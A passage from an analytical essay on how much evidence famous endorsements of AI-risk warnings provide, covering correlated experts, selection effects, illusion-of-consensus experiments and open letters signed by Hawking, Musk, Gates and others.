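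A fourth endorser with different knowledge changes the result a good deal. Suppose she catches 20 percent of all decisive flaws, as the others do, but every flaw she catches lies in the blind spot. Her endorsement then has a ratio of about 1.39, nearly as high as the combined ratio of the first three, and raises the reader's belief from 58 percent to 66 percent. Among the people who warned about AI in 2014, the obvious candidate is Stuart Russell, who had seen small AI systems pursue badly stated goals.

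### What research on correlated experts adds

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem, in which several experts estimate a quantity and their errors tend to go in the same direction. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a group of such experts is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on that number "tend to be remarkably low".

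The reason is that averaging helps only when errors cancel. If n independent experts are equally accurate, the variance of their average (the usual measure of how widely it scatters around the truth) is one expert's variance divided by n. If J experts have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance of their average is one expert's variance multiplied by [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

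n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.6, three experts are worth about 1.4 independent ones. As J grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand experts are worth less than 1.7. The blind-spot model has a similar limit. Two endorsers with separate chances produce a ratio of 1.56, more than any number of endorsers with the shared blind spot can produce.

Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If the errors of the *Time* staff were as strongly correlated as their forecasts, the thirteen together provided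 about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. That figure is probably too low, because good forecasters also agree when they are right, and the formula should discount their agreement only for shared errors.

Broomell and Budescu also model where such correlations come from. In their model, each expert takes a set of clues, gives each a weight and adds some random error. The correlation between experts depends heavily on how far the clues agree with each other, and it rises further if the experts weight them similarly. People who learned about superintelligence from the same few writers had much the same clues. Random error lowers the correlation, so disagreement among experts may only mean that they are careless. The paper also reports a result by the psychologist Robin Hogarth that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be worth more than one with a better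 individual record. The example of the fourth endorser fits this result.

The closest parallel to the blind spot comes from the theory of juries. According to a theorem that goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, a majority becomes practically certain to be right as the jury grows, provided each juror is right more often than not and their votes are conditionally independent. Dietrich and List (2004) found this implausible in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Suppose the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the same hair, and adding jurors doesn't make it less misleading. Somebody who knew the defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors wrongly vote to acquit would expect the eleventh to do the same.

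Dietrich and List proved that under these conditions the reliability of the majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, and goes no higher. If the evidence would mislead even an ideal observer one time in ten, a jury of a million is still wrong about one time in ten. A large jury removes the mistakes that individual jurors make in reading the evidence, but it can't correct for misleading evidence. Dietrich and List contrast this with earlier models in which some jurors follow an opinion leader. In those models, a bigger jury still approaches certainty, only more slowly, as long as the votes aren't too highly correlated. So if Gates sometimes follows Musk, a reader can compensate by asking more people, but asking more people won't help if everyone would overlook the same flaw.

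The strength of the agreement may not be a good guide. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared expert panels' forecasts with what later happened and concluded that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

### Who gets heard

The model so far depends on the reader knowing whom to ask about. In reality, she hears from people who choose to speak, and readers who find a book unconvincing seldom do.

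Suppose that 100 famous people read *Superintelligence*. Each has a 25 percent chance of being persuaded if the book's argument is sound and a 20 percent chance if it is flawed. Those who are persuaded say so, and the rest say nothing. For simplicity, assume that their reactions are independent given whether the argument is sound. One person's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 25/20, or 1.25, the same as an endorsement from someone with d = 0.2.

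If the reader names three of the hundred in advance and all three then endorse the argument, the ratio is again about 1.95. If she names nobody and learns from the newspapers that at least three famous people found the book persuasive, the ratio exceeds 1 by less than one ten-millionth. A sound argument would persuade about 25 of the hundred and a flawed one about 20, so at least three endorsements are practically certain in both cases. The newspaper reports therefore give her almost no evidence that the argument is sound, even if they contain the same three names and quotations as before.

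How much the news is worth depends on how many people could have made it:

| Famous people who read the book | Likelihood ratio of "at least three endorsed it" | Reader's belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.95 | 66% |
| 10 | 1.47 | 60% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 53% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 50% |

The silent readers would be informative if she could count them. If she learned that exactly three of the hundred were persuaded, the evidence would turn sharply against the argument, with a ratio of about 1 to 270. (In practice, a result so far below both 25 and 20 would mainly tell her that she had guessed the percentages wrong.)

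Hawking, Musk and Gates fall between the extremes. Nobody named them in advance, and people discuss them together because they spoke. But they were already well known, not obscure people a journalist had found for a story. Anyone listing the ten best-known figures in science and computing in 2013 would have included Hawking and Gates, and quite possibly Musk. We don't know how many others on such a list read the argument and were unconvinced.

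Audiences select themselves too. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had written with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 audience members before and after the talk. Beforehand, their median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction or something similar was about 50 percent. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent in answer to a similar question. Self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Harvard question asked people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. But interviews with people arriving at the talk would still have given a misleading picture of public opinion.

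### Doubters who leave early

Reading an argument as long as Bostrom's filters its audience a second time. The economist Philip Trammell described this process in a blog post, quoted at length on LessWrong in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). People hear an unusual claim and a first round of arguments for it. Those who find the arguments weak leave, while the rest stay and raise objections, and believers reply with a second round. Some doubters leave at each round, so after a few rounds most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim. Trammell argues that this can happen even if most people would reject the claim after a full hearing, because only those who liked the early arguments hear the later ones.

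Suppose a flawed argument has five rounds, and each convinces 70 percent of the people who hear it. If only those convinced continue, then of 1,000 people who start, 240 reach the fifth round and 168 come out convinced. The believers can truthfully say that 70 percent of those who heard the whole case agree with it, although it convinced only 17 percent of those who began. They can also say that each of the 832 doubters dropped out at a round that convinced most people who heard it. Trammell thought this particularly treacherous because it makes every individual sceptic look unreasonable.

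If the argument is sound and each round convinces 75 percent of people instead of 70, then 75 percent of those who reach the last round agree, instead of 70. Learning that one person who reached the last round agrees therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 75/70, or 1.07. If the reader had chosen someone before the first round and that person was still convinced after the last, the ratio would be about 1.41. "Most people who have really engaged with this believe it" is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds.

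Replies on LessWrong were mixed. Raemon wrote that he had held back from accepting the case for AI risk because he could imagine clever arguments persuading him of something false. Reading the critics over about four years persuaded him, because he found that they failed to address the main points. That is reasonable to take into account, and Noosphere89 accepted it as some evidence. But the critics are a selected group too. People who reject an argument at the first step rarely write a careful reply to the fifth, so the written criticism may be weaker than the best unwritten objections. Another user, 1a3orn, had taken this further, arguing that a movement whose early stages put people off will meet fewer objections later because the people who would have raised them have left.

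One way to test Trammell's account is to keep the doubters in the discussion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that came close to this, in which 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger worked through the arguments together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved far towards the other. The sceptics remained unpersuaded after hearing the later rounds of argument, as Trammell would expect, but the worried group also remained unpersuaded after hearing the best objections.

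The Harvard audience fits his account less well. If long exposure to the subject filtered out doubters, the people who knew most about it should have arrived with the highest estimates. Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between how much people had read and what they believed beforehand. Still, everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and that choice may have filtered out doubters among the newcomers as thoroughly as years of reading had among the rest.

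### From the argument to its conclusion

The model gives the reader's confidence that Bostrom's argument is sound. Her confidence that superintelligence is dangerous is a different number, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues, who worked at Bostrom's institute, set out the relation between them. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | A false) × P(A false)

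They were concerned with reassuring arguments. Suppose a report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster in that case is one in a thousand, then the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. They note that the same reasoning works in reverse for arguments that make a disaster seem almost certain, where doubt about the argument should lower the estimate.

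Suppose the reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that superintelligence would be disastrous if Bostrom's argument is sound, and a 20 percent chance if it is flawed, since something else might still go wrong. With even odds on the argument, she starts at 50 percent for the conclusion too. The three endorsers with the shared blind spot raise her confidence in the argument from 50 percent to 58. Her confidence in the conclusion becomes:

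0.8 × 0.584 + 0.2 × 0.416 = 0.55

She has moved by five points instead of eight because the size of the shift depends on the gap between 80 and 20 percent. A reader who already thought the danger 70 percent likely for reasons unrelated to Bostrom would move by less than one point, because his argument makes little difference to her estimate.

A new argument can raise a reader's confidence more than several endorsements of the old one. Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that everything supporting the estimate is flawed. If the reader finds an unrelated argument for the same conclusion, and it too has an even chance of being sound, the probability that both are flawed is 25 percent. On the same assumptions as before, her confidence in the conclusion rises from 50 percent to 65 percent, three times the increase produced by the three endorsers.

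### Which inputs matter, and how to learn them

The number of endorsers matters very little once they share a blind spot. With three endorsers, the reader's belief is 58.4 percent. Adding seven more raises it to only 58.8 percent, as does having the original three catch every flaw outside the blind spot. But if the blind spot shrinks from 70 percent of possible flaws to 40 percent, and each endorser still catches two thirds of the rest, her belief rises to 70 percent. The other input that can have a large effect is the number of people who read the book and kept quiet, since it can reduce the ratio from 1.95 to 1.

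The best evidence about a blind spot is what the endorsers said at the time. A reader can list the most serious objections critics have raised since and check which ones an endorser mentioned or answered. Musk answered none of them in his tweet. Gates's remarks at Boao suggest that he would have noticed a mistake about how fast a machine might overtake people, but they give little sign that he would have noticed one about controlling the machine.

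An endorser's chance of catching flaws is harder to estimate. In principle, one could give the endorser ten arguments, five of them with decisive mistakes, and see which ones he accepts. Without such a test, one can still count how many of the ideas a billionaire praised in the past later failed. The ideas he declined to praise would be just as useful, but most of them were never recorded.

Selection is the easiest problem to fix, because researchers can choose people before asking for their views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that asked how familiar they were with safety research and how various arguments changed their views. Such a survey records the people an argument fails to persuade as well as those it persuades, though it can still miss experts who decline to take part.

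In the Harvard study, 29 of the 89 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them after about an hour of talk and discussion. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them, though that group is too small to support a conclusion. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. This measures how sure we can be that the audience moved, and is not evidence that the audience was right to move or that the danger is real. To learn that from persuasion rates, we would also need to know how many people a mistaken argument would have moved. Another audience would have to hear an equally polished speaker make an equally alarming case for something the organisers knew to be false.

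## How audiences count many names that share one source

Unlike the reader in these calculations, real readers seldom know whether endorsers share a blind spot or how many famous people have read the book. Most saw the three warnings in news stories that listed the names together and gave little information about how the men were connected.

### How Gates came to join Hawking

In his Reddit answer of January 28, 2015, Gates said that he agreed with Musk "and some others". Journalists soon named Hawking as one of the others. Quartz's headline said that Gates "joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking". Crowe (2015), in *Bill Gates*, a story for the trade site The Robot Report, opened by reporting that Gates agreed with both men. The first sentence of TechRadar's *Scared of robots* left out Musk and said Gates was joining Hawking, whom he hadn't mentioned. In February, the headline of BGR's *Bill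 Gates Is The Latest Brilliant Person* went on to say he was warning that AI "could kill us all". Gates had written only that machine intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern" a few decades after machines took over many jobs.

The guess about Hawking was reasonable, since he had given his BBC interview only eight weeks earlier. But anyone who saw these headlines would have counted three men who had each made up his own mind. Quartz did mention that Musk had pledged $10 million to FLI and, further down, that Hawking had written his 2014 article with Tegmark, the institute's co-founder. A very attentive reader could have worked out that two of the three men had ties to the same small organisation. But Quartz didn't make the connection, and hardly anyone reads a short news item that closely.

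In March 2016 a Reddit user asked Gates about regulating AI "before it is too late", and Gates himself replied that he shared "the view of Musk and Hawking", according to Fortune's *The Best Reddit AMAs* (2016). He may have read Hawking in the meantime, or he may have picked up the grouping from a year of news stories about himself. His worry had also changed. In 2015 he had talked about the intelligence of the machines, but now he said the danger arose when a few people controlled a platform with extreme intelligence. Hutt's headline for the reply was "I agree with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about artificial intelligence". Anyone who remembered the headlines of 2015 would have thought Gates was repeating himself.

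### From the newspapers to Parliament

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist of technology Vassilis Galanos put public statements from 2014 to 2018 about AI as an existential threat in chronological order and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the commentators "expanding experts", people whose undoubted expertise in one field lends them authority in another. Galanos found that they had helped to shape policy while AI specialists were largely absent from the debate, and recommended that governments involve the specialists. Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), adds that 2016 proposals to regulate AI and robots often cited Hawking.

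The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), a record of the first session of its inquiry into robotics and AI on May 24, 2016, shows how this could happen. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, quoted Musk's line about "summoning the demon" in her opening question. The committee also had a joint written submission from four organisations: Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project. Musk was FLI's adviser and biggest donor, and Galanos points out in the thesis that Bostrom had ties to FLI and CSER as well as his own institute. A committee member who counted Musk and each organisation separately would have counted five opinions when far fewer were independent.

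Specialists did testify at the same hearing. Blackwood put her question about Musk to Nick Jennings, who sat on the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, and he answered that general AI was "an extremely long way away". The next witness, Stephen Muggleton, represented a professional association of AI researchers. Neither examined the argument behind Musk's remark. Later Jim Dowd, another member, asked about the fear that people were creating something they might be unable to control. Philip Nelson, who chaired Britain's research councils, replied by citing the good accident record of driverless cars in California. So the committee learned very little about whether Bostrom was right.

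Galanos's method has limits too. A chronology can show that Hawking spoke before officials quoted him, but the officials might have written a similar document without him. By the time of the hearing, a computer had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go, which gave politicians a separate reason to be interested in AI. The thesis also dates Gates's public support for Hawking and Musk to 2014, though Gates's Reddit answer came in January 2015. Galanos is also a critic of the people in the chronology. In the talk abstract *AI hype and experts*, Galanos (2019) promises to explain why Bostrom's book rests on "suspicious data in terms of expertise".

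Specialists would not have been disinterested witnesses either. Galanos interviewed 25 of them in Britain for the thesis, and many admitted making slightly exaggerated promises to win funding. More recently, some of the best-known people to give warnings have been specialists. Galanos's later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, gives an important role to Geoffrey Hinton, a specialist in neural networks.

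Politicians can keep quoting famous people for years. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Alton, 2025), the peer who chairs the committee wrote that he had quoted the warnings of Hawking and Hinton to explain why its work mattered. Quoting them together makes them sound like witnesses of the same kind, even though Hinton helped to invent the technology behind modern chatbots and Hawking, who had died seven years earlier, never saw one.

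### Four articles and one expert

People often fail to notice that several reports go back to one source. By one count, four fifths of a sample of 45 blogs that deny climate science relied on a single blog about polar bears, whose author had done no original research. Psychologists have studied whether readers would discount such repetition if they noticed it.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran five experiments, each with 240 US adults recruited online. In the first, people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic article, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same mix, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group, the baseline, read one article on each side. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed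 that the economy would improve.

Readers who saw four articles citing the same expert gave ratings 13 points above the baseline. With four different experts, ratings were 15 points above it, and the two-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance. If readers had been counting experts, they would have treated the four articles citing one expert like a single article, because there was still only one expert on each side. They had not simply missed the repeated name, since they were good at identifying the experts they had read about and the result held even among those who identified every one correctly.

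Participants may have assumed that four journalists would quote the same economist only if he was good. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the journalists in the second experiment with students writing essays about a tax proposal in Sweden, who could not have checked anything. They also put the same six facts into every favourable essay, so that reading four gave no more information than reading one. The result was nearly the same. In the third experiment, they returned to the articles about Japan and asked people to name the sources before giving a rating. In the fourth, they first asked whether articles would be more believable if each cited its own source or if all cited the same one. Half of the participants chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16 percent preferred a single source.

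| What people read | Rise in agreement with four sources | Rise with one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| News about Japan, after naming the sources | 14 points | 11 points |
| News about Japan, among those who had said separate sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
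| News about a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

The fourth row is the most surprising because these participants had just stated the right principle and then seemed to ignore it. It is also the weakest result, because it covers only about half of the sample and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of six points. Yousif and colleagues also found a hint of discounting in the third experiment when they left out the most extreme ratings.

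In the bear experiment, by contrast, when four articles about a bear on a school campus all relied on one student, people gave the three extra articles little or no weight. Seeing a bear takes no expertise, so readers can easily tell that all four reports rest on one person's sighting. The crossroads accident is similar, since anyone can see that Ben learned nothing about the traffic light over supper. With an economic forecast, readers find it harder to say what would count as a second person checking independently. The danger of superintelligence is much more like Japan's economy than like a bear, so people are likely to count repeated warnings about it as independent.

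Some of this overcounting may be defensible. The forecaster in Porto Alegre showed that followers add evidence if they are good judges of whom to follow, and some participants in these studies seem to reason this way. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues report in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* that people who saw one source cited repeatedly often wrote that it must be especially credible. That inference is shaky for the students, and it fails for headlines about Gates, because the journalists chose a famous name and had no need to judge whether he was right.

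### What later experiments changed

Later studies have found that people give separate sources some extra credit, but usually not much. A 2022 study by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes found that separate sources persuaded people more only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were separate. Alister and colleagues showed people mock social media posts about claims, for example that narcissists are more politically engaged. The advantage for different experts was small on average, and only 23 percent of participants consistently preferred them.

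Connor Desai and colleagues suspected that four articles were too few for people to tire of the same name. They showed people posts from invented news outlets about genetically modified crops, beginning with one in favour and one against. Nine more posts in favour followed in three batches, and people rated their confidence after each batch. Some people saw a new expert each time, and others saw the same expert in every favourable post. After the first batch, confidence had risen about equally in both groups. It then kept rising for people who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one. A second experiment, in which the experts opposed the crops, gave the same pattern. The researchers analysed answers from 132 people in the first experiment and 146 in the second.

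This result is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The posts came one after another, named the expert every time and concerned a subject on which few people have firm views. The researchers also excluded the few participants who misremembered how many experts they had seen. News about AI reaches people over months, often with the source missing. A reader who sees Hawking quoted in May, Musk in August and Gates in January will not notice that Bostrom is a repeated source if the articles don't name him.

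Repetition can also make people believe a claim without their counting who said it. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio showed people real news headlines, some of them three times, and later asked them to judge how true those headlines and some new ones were. Across three experiments with 718 people, the repeated headlines seemed truer. It made no difference whether one person had shared a headline three times or three people had shared it once each, or whether the wording changed. The most likely explanation is that familiar ideas are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If so, ten stories that quote Hawking's BBC sentence make the danger seem more real even to readers who know he said it only once.

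The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied the problem without experts or news in a laboratory experiment, published in 2019 as *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Participants estimated a hidden number. Four computers each produced a clue, equal to the hidden number plus a random error. Some participants saw the four clues. The others saw the first computer's clue and three reports, each the average of that clue and one of the other three. The experimenters told this second group exactly how the reports were calculated.

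Suppose the clues are 12, 4, 4 and 4. The people who get reports see 12, 8, 8 and 8, which average 9. Since each 8 is the average of 12 and another clue, they can work out that the other clues are all 4 and that the original clues average 6. Many participants didn't do this, and their estimates leaned too far towards the first clue. Others corrected for the repetition almost completely. Enke and Zimmermann found that people did better when the problem was simpler or when something drew their attention to the clue the reports shared.

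Gates's remarks at the Boao Forum were this kind of mixture, drawing partly on his own knowledge of computers and partly on what he had probably read in Bostrom. A listener who wants to count only the new part has to subtract Bostrom's without knowing the proportions. Participants in the laboratory often got this subtraction wrong even though they had an exact formula.

### A celebrity's own words

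Unlike these experiments, a field experiment in Indonesia involved celebrities. It separated the effect of a celebrity's reach from the effect of people knowing that the message comes from a celebrity, though the two usually occur together.

*When Celebrities Speak*, a 2019 paper by Vivi Alatas and colleagues, describes an experiment on Twitter. The researchers persuaded 46 prominent people and organisations, with 7.8 million followers in total, to let the researchers post pro-vaccination messages from their accounts. They decided at random whether a celebrity's account posted a message as its own or retweeted it from an ordinary user. The experiment relied on how Twitter displayed retweets. If a follower retweeted a message that the celebrity had written, the follower's own followers saw the celebrity's name on it. If the celebrity had only retweeted the message, they saw the ordinary user's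 name and no sign of the celebrity's involvement. Similar messages therefore reached these users by the same route, some with the celebrity's name and some without it.

People were far more likely to like or retweet the messages when they could see that a celebrity had written them, so fame did more than put the messages in front of people. Among the celebrities' direct followers, messages also did better when the celebrity wrote them than when the celebrity passed them on from someone else. Messages that cited a source for their claim spread less than those that did not.

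If people treat warnings about AI in the same way, the versions that spread most widely will be those in which a famous person speaks for himself and gives no source. The source can then be lost without anyone concealing it. Musk named Bostrom's book in his tweet about nuclear weapons, but he named nobody in his remark about "summoning the demon," which Blackwood quoted in Parliament. Hawking credited Omohundro in his Reddit answers, but few people who remember the warning remember that.

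However, people can like a message without believing it, and Alatas and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that the campaign changed what people believed about vaccines. The celebrities had no special knowledge of medicine, and the message was sound because doctors had tested it beforehand. As with Musk's tweet, their fame would have drawn much the same attention to a false message.

### What people sign

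In newspaper coverage, names become attached to a claim one at a time, but the organisers of an open letter collect them in advance and attach them all to the same text. The signers do not write the text and usually can't change it, so their agreement on the wording has no value as evidence. The value of each signature depends on what the text commits the signer to and whether the signer has any first-hand knowledge of the subject.

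Organisers have used this method on a large scale four times since 2015, and the table lists a few signers from each.

| Statement | What a signer agreed to | Signers who had worked on AI | Some of the famous names |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's open letter, January 2015 | Researchers should do more to make AI "robust and beneficial" | Russell, Norvig, Hassabis, Yann LeCun | Hawking, Musk |
| FLI's pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Russell, Yoshua Bengio | Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari |
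| Center for AI Safety's statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Russell, Bengio, Hinton, Hassabis | Gates |
| FLI's statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Russell, Bengio, Hinton | Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am |

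The January 2015 letter is the one people most often misremember. Darrow (2015) reported that July, in *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*, that Hawking, Musk and others had signed a letter drafted by FLI that urged caution with AI. Gates is not known to have signed it, but his name has become attached to it. In 2018, The Entrepreneurs Network's blog post *Artificial Intelligence?* referred to a dozen AI experts who "also signed the Hawkins/Musk/Gates" document, getting Hawking's name wrong and apparently adding Gates's. After three years of reading the names together, people could easily make that mistake.

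The letter was also much milder than its reputation suggests. It did not say that AI might destroy humanity, and a researcher could sign it merely because he wanted AI systems to do what their users intend. Norvig signed, though a LessWrong reader had thought him lukewarm about the danger. LeCun, then the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, and he has often dismissed the idea that machines will take over since then. Their signatures are fair evidence that experts thought safety research worthwhile, but not that experts agreed with Bostrom. Hawking's and Musk's signatures add little to what both men had already said, and both advised the institute that had drafted the letter.

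Signing the 2023 pause letter was a bigger commitment, because signers had to support a particular policy with downsides. But they could support it for different reasons. The letter mentioned propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control over civilisation, so someone worried only about jobs could sign it sincerely. Signatures were also poorly verified at first, and LeCun's name was listed for a time although he had not signed and disagreed with the letter.

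Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, avoided the problem of mixed motives with a one-sentence statement that named extinction and compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can both sign, since even a 1 percent chance of extinction is worth a great deal of effort to reduce. Gates signed it the same year he wrote that recent advances had not made the loss of control more urgent. These positions are consistent, but a newspaper reader who counted his name with Hinton's would have thought the two men were equally alarmed.

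This statement has the best claim of the four to be new evidence because of who else signed it. Hinton had just left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely and that recent systems had changed his mind about how soon machines might become more intelligent than people. Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, warning about their own products, whose abilities they had seen before the public did. But they too were extrapolating about how a far more capable machine would behave, and, like Musk, they could profit from making their products sound powerful.

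In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the statement's phrase about the risk of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the assumptions behind such warnings. They argue that the standing of the signers gives these warnings legitimacy and brings them media attention. Von der Leyen's speech showed that the warning had reached the head of the Commission. But it relayed the statement, so people who had already read the list of signers learned nothing from it about the danger.

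In October 2025 the organisers went much further beyond science for signatories. Prince Harry and Meghan signed the statement on superintelligence, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hardly any of these people could judge whether a superintelligence would be controllable. But half of what they signed was a demand for public consent, and they could say what they would accept without understanding neural networks. The breadth of the list is reasonable evidence of a political fact, that opposition to a race for superintelligence crosses party lines.

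Adding the four lists together would be a mistake, because Russell and Bengio signed all of them and FLI organised three. Hinton and Bengio worked on the same methods for decades and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun. LeCun looked at much the same evidence and came to the opposite view, which shows that experts can interpret it differently. Still, an expert who signs again after eight years may have learned something in between. Hinton was reporting a change of mind when he signed in 2023, so a reader who counted his signature on the mild 2015 statement should count the later one as well.

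In September 2026 the best-known support for a slowdown came from three people rather than a long list of names. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed Amodei's call to slow the most advanced AI development. All three run companies that build such systems and can watch them improve from the inside, so their agreement is better informed than any actor's. They are also competitors, and each may hope that a slowdown would bind the others.

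### Praise on a book's cover

Book endorsements resemble signatures, except that endorsers write their own words. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 with praise from Fry, the actor Mark Ruffalo and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. The title is the book's thesis, which is far stronger than anything in the four statements. Did the endorsers accept that thesis?

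Some endorsers clearly agreed with the book. Fry wrote that he wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read it, and he signed the statement on superintelligence a month later. Bernanke recommended the book as a clear and compelling account of risks that advanced AI "could pose", which falls well short of agreeing that everyone will die. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination on his part. He still said that the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

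Shanahan had run an AI organisation and disagreed with the book's main claim, yet his name appeared among its supporters, so anyone counting names would put him on the wrong side. Readers learn more from his words than from Fry's, because his show that an informed reader who was not convinced could still find the argument worth answering. Publishers print only the praise that helps them, so other informed readers may have given harsher responses that were not printed.

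Tegmark, whose institute organised three of the four statements, also praised the book. He had been making a similar case for more than ten years, so readers learned very little from his endorsement that they could not have predicted.

### Why organisers want famous names

The organisers present their statements more as a way to get people talking about AI's risks than as proof of them. In the note accompanying its 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety said that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to open up discussion. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. FLI gave nearly the same reason for its October 2025 statement.

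Suppose that sixty of a hundred AI researchers are privately worried, but each of them thinks she is almost alone. Perhaps five say publicly that they are worried, and the rest keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. If a famous and respected colleague then signs a statement, and forty of the others follow, outsiders can see something close to the true number. The colleague has contributed no evidence about AI, but has made it possible for people with evidence to give theirs. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urged people who were worried about AI to say so plainly, without apologising for how strange it sounded.

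By this standard, Hawking and Musk may have achieved a good deal. One LessWrong reader discussing the 2014 article was excited to see Russell's name on it, and Hawking's fame as a physicist must have made it easier for an AI researcher to appear alongside him. Nobody has measured how many researchers spoke up because the three men had, so this account is plausible but untested.

When a fear becomes more acceptable to voice, testimony about it becomes harder to weigh. A researcher who voiced this fear in 2005 risked ridicule, so she probably meant it. By October 2025, a person could sign alongside Nobel laureates and a prince, and some will have signed to be associated with them. As signing gets easier, more worried people sign, but so do more people who have never thought about the question. Readers can partly correct for this by looking for signers who had something to lose or who added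 their own reasons. Russell, for example, added a short comment to the October statement. He wrote that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense and amounted to requiring adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers say it could cause human extinction.

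## Whether the names matter to a reader who has studied the argument

Most people who weigh a list of signatures haven't examined the argument behind it. A reader who works through *Superintelligence* can judge Bostrom's reasoning for herself and no longer has to guess its quality from Musk's opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earlier writers Bostrom drew on, thought opinions like Musk's should count for very little with such a reader. He made the general case in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), seven years before the book appeared.

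### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Arthur who hears surprising claims from four people. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a claim about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90 percent likely to be true and Charles's 10 percent. David and Ernie each make a claim about physics and give their best argument for it. David's argument is good and Ernie's is poor, so Arthur again thinks the first claim is 90 percent likely and the second 10 percent.

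Arthur then learns that Barry and Charles have equally good arguments, and that David and Ernie have the same credentials. Barry now has hardly any advantage over Charles, but David keeps a large one over Ernie. So a person who fully understands the arguments has little left to learn from the authorities, even though a person who knows what the authorities think still wants to hear their arguments.

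A garden sprinkler illustrates the difference. It runs for 10 percent of the night, and when it is running, there is a 90 percent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90 percent, and learning that it is also night shouldn't change that, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In this sense, the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

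Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion works the same way:

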